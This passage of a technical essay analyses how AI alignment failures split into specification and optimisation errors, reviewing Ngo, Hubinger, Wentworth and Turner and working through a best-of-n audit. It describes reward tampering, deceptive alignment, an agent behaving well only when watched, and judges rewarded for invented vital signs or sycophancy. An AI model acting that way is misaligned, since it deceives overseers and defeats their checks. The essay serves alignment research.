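Ngo points out that this diagnosis requires evaluating the original reward function in the new environment. That is reasonable if the environments are similar or the reward is general, such as a human judgement. If the environment changes a lot, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward, and the diagnosis depends on which one the analyst picks.

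The agent in the maze example learned to seek red things because every door in its training mazes was red. Suppose a person trained it by pressing a button whenever it reached a door, and never decided whether the button stood for doors or for red things. In new mazes with blue doors, the agent goes to red objects instead. Let U be 1 if the agent reaches the door and 0 otherwise, and suppose Π contains only a policy that seeks doors and the deployed policy, which seeks red things.

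| What S rewards | Where S is scored | O | N | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | New mazes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Red things | New mazes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either | Training mazes | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row both policies earn the full reward, and N uses the one that does worse on U. The agent's behaviour and the designers' loss are the same in every row, but the whole error moves between O and N. Designers should therefore write down how S applies to new situations before they see any failures. If they haven't, they should report the result for each reasonable extension of S.

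Reward tampering creates a similar ambiguity. If an agent overwrites the stored value of its reward, S is high according to that value but may be low according to the formula that was supposed to produce it. Ngo puts such failures in a separate category.

### When one failure has two causes

Suppose S still ignores breakage, and the delivery robot misses a turning and ends up in a busy loading bay, where it breaks 10% of its parcels because it is moving fast. The direct route is empty, so the robot would break nothing on that route at any speed.

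| Route | Speed | Minutes | J_S | J_U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Fast | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Direct | Slow | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Loading bay (deployed) | Fast | 7 | 23 | 13 |
| Loading bay | Slow | 12 | 18 | 18 |

The test points to optimisation, because the wanted behaviour, the fast direct route, scores 25 on S and the deployed policy scores 23. But O accounts for only 2 of the 12 points in T, and N is 0. The other 10 points come from the term D(π_S) − D(π̂), because S overrates the deployed policy by 10.

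Fixing the navigation would recover all 12 points. Adding breakage to S and leaving the navigation alone would make the robot slow down in the loading bay, which would recover 5. These separate recoveries add up to 17 points, more than the 12 the robot loses, because the two repairs prevent some of the same breakages. A statement such as "60% of the failure was due to the specification" therefore has no clear meaning here. Reporting what each repair would recover is more useful, since the owner can also use it to decide which to try first.

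Ngo's second definition also looks at causes. An agent's behaviour in a new situation depends on the rewards it received in training and on its *inductive biases*, the tendencies that make a learning system generalise one way rather than another. Both contribute to every action, so Ngo suggests asking how much the training rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few rewards would have been enough, and clearly inner if it came from a bias strong enough to survive extensive corrections.

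This avoids scoring S in the new environment, but it makes the diagnosis depend on the tools available at the time. If developers learn to reward a network for its internal activations as well as its actions, they will be able to prevent more failures by changing the reward, so more failures will count as outer. Ngo considers this an advantage, because turning an inner failure into a more visible outer one is a step towards fixing it.

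### Why the optimisation gap is not inner misalignment

The deployed robot loses 4 points on S because it takes wrong turns. Another robot might know the way perfectly but have learned to value waste paper, and spend 4 minutes of each trip collecting it. If it breaks parcels just as often, both robots have an O of 4 and a T of 16, so the numbers don't distinguish them.

The two robots pose different risks. If the owner gives both a better map, the lost one takes the direct route and its O falls to 0. The collector may use the map to find more paper, so its O may rise. A much more capable collector might also realise that its owner would stop it, and leave the paper alone whenever she was watching.

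Observing behaviour doesn't always show which kind of agent one has, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. The lost robot's route, for example, is optimal for a reward function that rewards those wrong turns. A commenter on Ngo's post suggests that an agent could count as competent either if it scores well on a reward function that observers find reasonable, or if it seeks things that help with most goals, such as staying alive in a game. Both definitions require observers to judge which goals are plausible. Giving both robots the map provides better evidence than watching one trip, because the two explanations predict different results.

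A system can also have the wrong learned objective while its O is near zero, as the CoinRun agent did until the coin moved. A more worrying possibility is *deceptive alignment*, where a system recognises that it is in training and behaves as its trainers want until they deploy it. Its O in training would be close to zero because it was hiding a different objective, so measuring O more precisely in training would not reveal the problem.

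N is closer to outer misalignment than O is to inner misalignment. Under Hubinger's later definition, an objective is outer aligned if every model that is optimal for it, given perfect optimisation and unlimited data, is aligned. If N is calculated with the worst of any tied policies, it also covers every policy that is optimal for S. Unlike outer alignment, which is a yes-or-no property, N is an amount, and it covers only the policies in Π and the situations in the average.

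### Hubinger and Wentworth on changed situations

Writers who agree on the facts of a failure often classify it differently, mostly because they disagree about where changes between training and deployment belong. In 2020 Hubinger arranged the alignment terms as a tree, which a commenter describes in the discussion of *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (Wentworth, 2020). In this tree, alignment requires outer alignment and robustness. Robustness divides into *capability robustness*, which fails if the agent is far from optimal for the objective, and *objective robustness*, which fails if a competent agent has learned a different objective that also worked in training. Inner alignment is the part of objective robustness that concerns systems that are explicit optimisers.

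Under this scheme, an agent can be both outer and inner aligned and still fail through incompetence. The optimisation gap O, scored in deployment, combines capability failures and objective failures. The lost robot is an example of a capability failure, and the paper collector is an example of an objective failure.

Participants in the same discussion also disagreed about the phrase "unlimited data". More data from the training environment doesn't help if deployment is different, so Hubinger's definition assumes that the data include every situation from both training and deployment. A critic replied that the proportions of those situations still matter, and gave the example of medical scans that don't contain enough information to diagnose cancer with certainty.

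Suppose patients with a particular scan have cancer 60% of the time in training but 30% in deployment. If a diagnosis scores 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, the best answer for that scan is "cancer" if less than a third of the data come from deployment, and "no cancer" if more than a third do. So the definition doesn't determine a single best model until someone fixes the proportions of training and deployment data. N depends on these proportions in the same way.

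Wentworth includes the training environment in the outer objective, as in the last row of the maze table. An objective is then outer aligned only if every system that performs well in training also performs well in deployment. He argues that if outer alignment holds, inner alignment problems can arise only from imperfect optimisation. Suppose training returns a policy that pursues a harmful goal of its own. If the policy is optimal for the training objective, that objective scores a harmful policy as highly as any other, which is an outer failure. If the policy isn't optimal, training failed to optimise fully.

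Wentworth's examples come from evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce in their ancestral environment. He classifies the use of birth control as an outer failure, because wanting it did not reduce reproduction before it existed. He classifies masturbation as an inner failure, because it was always possible and presumably reduced reproduction a little, so complete optimisation would have removed it.

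One commenter objected that training never matches deployment exactly, so in practice every problem would count as outer. Wentworth answered that the environments don't have to match as long as the training procedure handles the differences that matter. In a later update, he accepted that others were using "outer alignment" in a way that excludes generalisation errors. He restated his claim in their terms, saying that outer alignment, no generalisation error and full optimisation together imply alignment.

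Much of this disagreement comes from the choice to score S in training or in deployment. The equation T = N + O + D(π_S) − D(π̂) holds under either choice, as long as every term uses the same one. Scoring S in deployment puts the effect of a changed environment mostly into O. Scoring it in training moves the effect to N or to the discrepancy terms, depending on how ties are broken.

Wentworth also argues that learned optimisers are a problem in their own right only if they exploit flaws in the training algorithm. Some genes exploit evolution in a similar way, by biasing which gene variants an organism passes on, so that they spread even if they make the organism less fit.

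The conclusion doesn't follow if the question is how much damage a failure does. An agent that generalises badly may just stop working if it has no goals, but a capable optimiser with a different goal may do far more harm, without having exploited any flaw in training. The three conditions rule out both failures, but they don't show that the two are equally bad when one of the conditions is missing.

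Another commenter proposed defining outer alignment as good behaviour on the training distribution, which makes an agent useful, and inner alignment as non-catastrophic behaviour in deployment, which makes it safe. This division sorts failures by where they happen and how bad they are, whereas O and N sort them by which score the agent lost. Its practical advantage is that designers can check outer alignment by watching the agent in training.

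### Definitions based on goals and on learning

Ngo's other two definitions start from the system's goals. He defines goals as internal representations of features of outcomes that correlate strongly with how valuable the system estimates those outcomes to be. A system is misaligned if the goals it values for their own sake correlate poorly with human preferences. The misalignment is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A system without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned under these definitions, so if the delivery robot races purely out of habit, it has a T of 16 but no misalignment.

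Ngo's last definition covers systems that keep learning after deployment. If the system's goals change easily in response to feedback and it still causes harm, the problem was the feedback, and he calls this an online outer failure. If the goals are hard to change, the cause came earlier in training. He sees no need for a sharp line between goals that take 10 updates to change and goals that take 100,000, but if one is needed, he suggests asking whether better feedback could have changed the goals before the system caused a catastrophe. The definitions of O and N already cover continued learning, because a policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the whole learning system counts as one policy.

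In *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent*, Harris (2020) applies the terms to training. He treats the human designer as one optimiser and gradient descent, which adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, as another working for the designer. An optimiser's capability is how much it improves its own objective over the whole run. Its alignment with the designer is the improvement in the designer's objective divided by the improvement in its own. The designer's capability is therefore gradient descent's capability multiplied by its alignment with the designer.

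For example, if gradient descent improves its own objective by 3 and the designer's by 6, its capability is 3 and its alignment is 2, which multiply to 6. Multiplying gradient descent's objective by 10 changes its capability to 30 and its alignment to 0.2, although the training hasn't changed. Harris acknowledged in the comments that, because of this, his alignment factor isn't unique. O depends on units in the same way.

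Harris assumed that gradient descent's own objective is to reduce the slope of the loss to zero. By this standard, a run that stops at a poor local minimum is as capable as one that reaches the best minimum, but less well aligned. He later said his formula for this objective was wrong. Gradient descent doesn't always reduce the slope. If it starts near the top of a hill in the loss, it first moves onto steeper ground. In any case, what he calls misalignment here is a shortfall on the training loss, which belongs entirely to the optimisation gap, O.

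### When the right objective is a poor one to train on

*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) defines two conditions for classifiers. *Internal alignment* holds if the loss function produces a model that does as well as possible on that loss function. *External alignment* holds if the loss function produces a model which, combined with a rule for turning its predictions into decisions, maximises the human's expected utility. In the notation used here, internal alignment means O = 0 and external alignment means T = 0. The paper has no separate term for N, and a system can fail both conditions even if its objective is exactly right.

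Their main example is a model that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They assume that missing a case is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, and they compare two ways to account for this. The first, which seems natural, is to train the model with a loss that gives pneumonia 99 times the weight of any other class. The second is to train on an ordinary unweighted loss and apply the weights to the finished model's predictions.

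| Average over five runs | Weighted loss (lower is better) | Human's utility (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the weights | 0.805 | 0.292 |
| Weights applied afterwards | 0.749 | 0.309 |

The model trained without the weights did better even on the weighted loss, so the optimisation gap O of the model trained with them is at least about 0.056. Autor and colleagues made seven comparisons, covering X-rays and everyday images, and training without the weights gave a lower average weighted loss in all of them. Average utility was higher in five and unchanged to three decimal places in the other two. They used each run's best result on the test data, which makes both methods look better than they are.

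They explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines how the model should answer given the information it has, and how much the model gains by learning more. If there are two classes and the model's information implies that a patient has pneumonia with probability q, the best prediction under the weighted loss is 99q/(99q + 1 − q), which is 92% for q = 0.1 and 99% for q = 0.5. The prediction barely changes although the evidence is much stronger, so over most of the range the model gains little by learning to tell such patients apart.

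The basic test assigns this failure to optimisation, but the usual remedies for an optimisation gap would not have fixed it. The best results came within the first ten passes through the data, so longer training would not have helped. The remedy was to train on a different loss and use the weighted one only to judge the result, so the objective that best describes what people want may not be the best one to train on.

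### Whether to split the problem at all

Turner (2022) makes a much broader version of this point in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*. He criticises the plan of writing an objective that captures what people want and then building a system that cares only about that objective, arguing that both steps are harder than necessary.

The problem with the first step is that an agent that cares about scoring well on an evaluation will look for mistakes in it. If designers train an agent to maximise how many diamonds a simulated expert expects from its plans, it cares about the expert's estimate rather than diamonds. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective has high-scoring inputs unrelated to what its designers wanted to measure. He adds that researchers have failed to find a safe objective even for simple tasks such as making diamonds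 or copying a strawberry, which suggests that the complexity of human values isn't the main obstacle.

He also doesn't think a reward has to describe the goal, as long as the series of rewards produces the intended behaviour. He compares a reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. Someone teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, even though that isn't the final goal.

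Turner argues against the second step using examples of human behaviour. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising his brain's reward signal. A woman who could stimulate her own brain through an implanted electrode came much closer, spending whole days doing so and neglecting her family and her health. He argues that perfect inner alignment is a strange thing to aim for if human values arise because people do not adopt their reward signal as a goal. He estimates the weight of this evidence at about one bit, which halves the odds that the two-step approach is a good one and would move someone who started at 50% to 33%.

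Several replies weaken Turner's case without answering all of it. Paul Christiano, whose description of the two-step plan Turner quotes from an interview, commented on a draft that the reward need not capture human preferences exactly. It only has to track them closely enough that the agent can't predict where the two differ in the states it can reach. This requirement is weaker, but still demanding for a very capable agent. A reader accepted the comparison of reward to a chisel but drew the opposite conclusion, that alignment is harder than it looked, because designers have less control over the result if rewards shape a system only indirectly. Turner himself doubts that a precise theory of how training shapes goals will arrive in time.

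In an imagined dialogue, Turner also considers the objection that rewarding results is sometimes the best approach. He agrees for chess, where the rules define winning exactly and a designer's own ideas about good moves could only get in the way. His disagreement with Hubinger was narrower than it first appeared. Hubinger told him privately that outer alignment could mean choosing a reward that describes the intended goal, such as collecting gold coins, even if a clever agent could earn the reward without achieving that goal. Hubinger has also said it is a mistake to define the terms as though the right method must be to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimises it.

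Christiano also had doubts about the split, and said in the same interview that one can't generally look at a system and label one part outer alignment and another part inner alignment. He mostly used the terms to describe the two-step plan, which he treated as one strategy among others.

One version of the plan avoids some of these criticisms because it makes no claim about the system's goals. For a chosen tolerance ε, let W(ε) be the largest total error T of any policy whose O is at most ε. The designers look for an S that makes W(ε) small, then show that the deployed policy's O is at most ε. Its T is then at most W(ε), with no discrepancy terms to add. In the earlier example where policy b scored 9.9 on S and 0 on U, W(0) is 0 but W(0.1) is 10, so it is not enough for T to be small at the optimum of S.

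This plan doesn't require a learned objective that matches S, and it treats a fatal mistake and a hostile act alike if they are equally bad. Turner's objection to the first step still applies, because every policy that nearly maximises S has to be acceptable. The second step also requires a guarantee about situations that may never occur in training, which in turn requires a reliable model of the environment.

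### What the objections do to the equation

Most of these arguments are about research strategy, not the algebra. As an earlier example showed, T can be 0 even when N and O are both positive. This would happen if a dog learned to stand on command even though lifting its paws all day would have earned it more treats. Turner's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat small values of N and O as necessary for success.

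Aligning an agent more closely with its reward can also do harm. Suppose an agent chooses plans by predicting the reward they will bring. If it comes to predict correctly that hacking its reward signal would bring an enormous reward, its predictions have improved, and in that sense so has its inner alignment. Say it scored 50 on S and 40 on U before hacking the signal, and scores 1,000 on S and 0 on U afterwards. O falls by 950 and T rises by 40. D(π̂) falls from −10 to −1,000, which adds 990 to the discrepancy terms, and −950 + 990 equals the rise in T. Lowering O is therefore a mistake when S rewards tampering.

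If an agent can tamper with its reward, the split also depends on whether S is the stored number or the mathematical formula, so a published split has to state which. Turner argues that if the objective is a number produced by a physical device, a sufficiently capable agent can always raise it by altering the device. Penalties for tampering don't prevent this, because the agent can accept them for a short time and then gain enough reward to outweigh them. If S is the stored number and Π includes such policies, π_S tampers and N may be close to the whole range of J_U, however carefully the designers wrote the reward. If S is the formula, altering the device earns nothing by itself and N may be small, but an agent that has learned to raise the stored number has a large O.

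## A worked audit and how to judge a claimed bound

The following example and its numbers are invented. A shop uses an AI assistant to answer customers' questions. For each question, a language model writes n replies, and the assistant sends the one that a reward model scores highest. This method, *best-of-n*, is one of the two that Gao and colleagues tested. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that it needs no further training.

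The specified objective S is the reward model's score, and the reference distribution μ is the language model's ordinary replies. Under μ, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The intended value U of a reply lies between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute error of S as an estimate of U is 0.02 under μ. Π contains every policy that is at most n times as likely as μ to give any reply. An auditor has to bound T for n = 4, 16 and 64.

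### The optimisation gap

All n replies score at or below s with probability sⁿ, so the highest score averages n/(n + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) derive the full distribution this way in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. The probability that the assistant sends a reply scoring between a and b is bⁿ − aⁿ, which is at most n times the probability under μ, b − a. The assistant is therefore at most n times as likely as μ to send any given reply, so it belongs to Π.

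The policy in Π with the highest J_S is the quantiliser that draws only from the top 1/n of replies. Its scores spread evenly from 1 − 1/n to 1, so they average 1 − 1/(2n). Subtracting the assistant's average gives:

**O = 1 − 1/(2n) − n/(n + 1) = (n − 1)/(2n(n + 1))**

The assistant falls short because its draws are sometimes unlucky. With n = 16, there is a 36% chance that none of the replies comes from the top sixteenth.

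### Adding the discrepancies

The general inequality is T ≤ O + D(π_U) − D(π̂). Both policies have a coverage factor of at most n, so neither discrepancy can exceed 0.02n in absolute value. If the auditor bounds the two discrepancies separately, together they add 2 × 0.02n = 0.04n to the bound on T.

| n | J_S(π̂) | O | Limit on each discrepancy | Bound on T, separate limits | Bound on T, joint limit |
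|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.800 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.028 | 0.32 | 0.668 | 0.348 |
| 64 | 0.985 | 0.008 | 1.28 | 2.568 | 1.288 |

The last column uses the tighter coverage bound, T ≤ O + Cε, in which the same average error of 0.02 has to account for both discrepancies.

For n = 64 both bounds are larger than 1, the whole range of U, so they are vacuous. The coverage factor is the cause, since O is smallest at n = 64. But coverage doesn't always grow with n. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely replies, where no policy can be more than twice as likely as the model to give either reply, whatever n is.

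The audit also treats 0.02 as exact. If it came from 20 completely wrong scores in a sample of 1,000, the true rate could be as high as about 0.029 at 95% confidence, which would raise the joint bound for n = 16 from 0.35 to 0.49.

### A failure that fits the evidence

Suppose every reply that scores above 0.98 is worthless, perhaps because it promises refunds that the shop doesn't give, and S is exactly right about all other replies. The mean absolute error is then 0.0198, within the auditor's figure.

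| n | Worthless replies sent | J_U(π̂) | J_U(π_U) | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.480 | 0.480 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.723 | 0.855 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 28% | 0.668 | 0.949 | 0.281 |
| 64 | 73% | 0.265 | 0.972 | 0.707 |

The joint bounds for n = 4 and n = 16 are therefore not far above a loss that could occur.

The first row shows a problem with comparing values of T across n. With n = 1, Π contains only μ, so the assistant is the best available policy and T is 0. Raising n to 4 makes the replies much better, but T rises because Π now includes better policies too. Measured against the policies allowed for n = 16, best-of-4 has a T of 0.226 instead of 0.132. To choose n, the shop should compare J_U(π̂) across settings, or compare T using the same Π for all of them. In this example, J_U(π̂) is highest at n = 7.

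Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, avoid the moving comparison by fixing the rival policy first. If the rival is never more than C times as likely as μ to give a reply, and n is at least C, the assistant's loss against it is at most a constant times

R exp(−n/C) + √n × (root mean square error under μ)

where R is the maximum reward. The first term falls as n grows, because the draws are more likely to include a reply as good as the rival's. The second term rises, because they are also more likely to include one that S badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss really does grow at about this rate. They don't give the constant, so the formula can't replace the numbers in the audit.

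In their experiments, the outcome depended on the reward model. They used Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, to answer school maths problems with n = 8,192. The smallest of four reward models lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy by 5.6% relative to single replies, while the other three raised it by between 4% and 13%. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also reports that accuracy fell at large n on three sets of test questions.

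### Judging what the assistant sends

The shop can improve on the coverage bound by checking the assistant's own replies. Suppose people judge 400 randomly chosen replies that the assistant sent with n = 16, and find that S scores them 0.05 too high on average.

The auditor needs a margin for sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality says that the average of m independent values, all within a range of width w, is within w√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) of the true mean with probability at least 1 − δ. An error in S can be anywhere from −1 to 1, so w is 2. With m = 400 and δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.136, and the true overrating is at most 0.186. This replaces the assistant's limit of 0.32:

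T ≤ 0.028 + 0.32 + 0.05 + 0.136 = 0.534

At 95% confidence, T is at most about 0.53. This is tighter than 0.668 but looser than the joint bound of 0.348, which needed no new judgements. An auditor who measures one discrepancy and bounds the other by coverage can't use the error the two share to tighten the bound.

The same judgements give a much tighter bound when used more simply. The bound of 0.53 allows for π_U having a J_S of 0.969 and being underrated by a further 0.32, which would put its intended value at 1.29 on a scale that ends at 1. Replacing 1.29 with 1 gives T ≤ 1 − J_U(π̂). If the sampled replies' scores average 0.941, as expected, the judges' values average 0.891. The margin for this average is only 0.068, because U has a range of 1. T is therefore at most 0.109 + 0.068, or about 0.18. This bound also rules out the failure described above, in which the assistant averaged 0.668.

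The judges have to look at replies the assistant sent because a reward model accurate under μ can be inaccurate on the replies that best-of-n picks, as *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, saw the consequence with a model that writes clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge rewarded notes for recording vital signs, including invented ones. The researchers corrected the judge using eight labelled notes from the untrained model, then trained the model against the corrected judge. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8%, while the original judge's score for completeness also went up.

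### The policy nobody has

Judging more replies would shrink the margin but would not measure D(π_U), because the shop can't sample from π_U without already knowing which replies have the highest U. The assistant's replies are a poor substitute because best-of-16 sends a reply that scores below 0.5 only about once in 65,000 questions. If S gives some excellent replies scores below 0.5, the shop will almost certainly miss them in 400 judgements.

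Labelling other replies helps only if they cover what π_U would do. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) replaces the unknown optimal policy with a reference computable from a fixed pool of data, and gives a coefficient for the resulting penalty. If the optimal policy uses a feature that the pool doesn't cover, the penalty is infinite, and no choice of labels from that pool can compensate.

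Dandapanthula and colleagues instead assume that U lies within a certain distance of S. They consider every reward function within that distance and the model that training on each would produce, then sample each reply in proportion to the highest probability that any of those models gives it. If the assumption is true, the samples cover the ideal model without anyone having to identify it. In a test with trivia questions, a model gave wrong answers 3.1% of the time, and optimising it for a judge that favoured agreement with the user raised this to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels from the original model left the error above 33%, while 256 labels from the new distribution reduced it to 2.1%. They acknowledge that the assumption is usually impossible to verify. In the shop's case, it would fail if S were badly wrong about replies that its designers had never considered.

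The bound of 0.18 avoids the problem because it relies only on the fact that no policy can average more than 1. But it counts any value that no reply could have achieved as part of the assistant's possible error.

### How much error is acceptable

T compares the assistant with the best policy, but the shop has to choose between the assistant and whatever it would do otherwise. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for a person, the principal, who can delegate decisions to an agent. It considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well aligned its values are, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options it has access to.

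They prove that delegating every possible decision requires near-perfect alignment. If the principal would still prefer option a to option b after learning the agent's beliefs and values, the agent must also prefer a. Otherwise she would do better to make that choice herself. A reward model that ranks even one pair of replies wrongly fails this standard, since some question might have only those two replies.

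Delegating a particular kind of decision is less demanding, because gains on some decisions can make up for losses on others. In one of their examples, Alice may open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. If she always opens it, she averages 2. Bob sees one value that isn't in the box, but he values opening it at either 4 more or 3 less than its payoff to Alice, with equal probability. His choices earn Alice an average of 1.92, so his better information almost makes up for his different values, and she should narrowly prefer to decide for herself.

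Herrmann and colleagues compare the two options by a score, the losses from wrong decisions minus the gains from right ones. This score can give the wrong answer when the agent and the principal face different payoffs. In another example, the box contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, and Alice never opens it on her own. Bob again sees one value that isn't in the box, values money by its square root (with a minus sign for losses) and charges $50. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that Alice should delegate, but the boxes Bob opens earn her only $23 per decision on average, so after the fee she is $27 worse off than if she kept the box shut. Even if she paid only when he opened a box, she would lose about $2. The calculation counts each losing box Bob refuses as a gain, and the fee inflates that gain by making the box look worse.

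Comparing expected intended value directly avoids this. The principal should delegate if J_U(π̂), minus any cost, is higher than what she would otherwise get. For the shop, the judgements imply that J_U(π̂) is at least 0.82. If the staff's replies average 0.75, the assistant is better. If they average 0.88, the evidence doesn't show that it is, although the bound on T is 0.18 in both cases.

The choice between the staff and the assistant can depend on how many questions each can answer. Suppose the staff can answer 1,000 questions a day at an average value of 0.88, and the assistant can answer all 3,000 that arrive at an average value of 0.82, for a total of 2,460. If an unanswered question is worth 0.7, because most customers find the answer elsewhere, relying on the staff gives 880 + 1,400 = 2,280, and the assistant is better. If an unanswered question is worth 0.8, relying on the staff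 gives 880 + 1,600 = 2,480, which is slightly better than the assistant.

The value of an unanswered question, which is Marklund and colleagues' baseline value, is also the threshold below which the assistant does harm. With a baseline of 0.7 and an orthogonal value of 0.1, the failing best-of-64 assistant, at 0.265, has fallen 73% of the way from the baseline to the orthogonal value.

### Questions for any claimed bound

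1. Which U does the bound concern? In the clinical experiment, U was another language model's rating, not a doctor's. The regret bound of Dandapanthula and colleagues also subtracts a KL penalty from U, so a small regret there need not mean a small loss of U itself. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* bounds the loss in win rate, which counts how often one reply beats another but not by how much.

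2. Which policies does it compare? A narrow Π makes T small by leaving out better policies, as n = 1 does for the shop. The claim should say what the best policy in Π could achieve.

3. Which distribution do the averages use? The shop's figures hold for the questions in its sample. If it starts selling medicines, both the 0.02 and the judges' 0.891 may be wrong for the new questions.

4. Is the error a worst case or an average? If S were never wrong by more than 0.02 on any reply, T for n = 64 would be at most 0.008 + 0.04 = 0.048. An average of 0.02 gives no bound at all. Even a worst-case figure can hide large differences. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates best-of-n exactly for two reward models that each overrate some output by as much as 0.9. One overrates rare outputs, and its true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 before falling towards 0.10. The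 other overrates a common output, and its true reward falls from the start.

5. Did anyone measure the error before or after optimisation? An error measured under μ needs a coverage factor, while one measured on the deployed policy's own outputs goes out of date when the policy changes. If the shop moves from n = 16 to n = 64, it needs new judgements.

6. Is the bound smaller than the range of U? If not, it rules nothing out. Once someone has measured J_U(π̂), the bound should also be smaller than the highest conceivable value minus that measurement. The shop's 0.53 passes the first test and fails the second.
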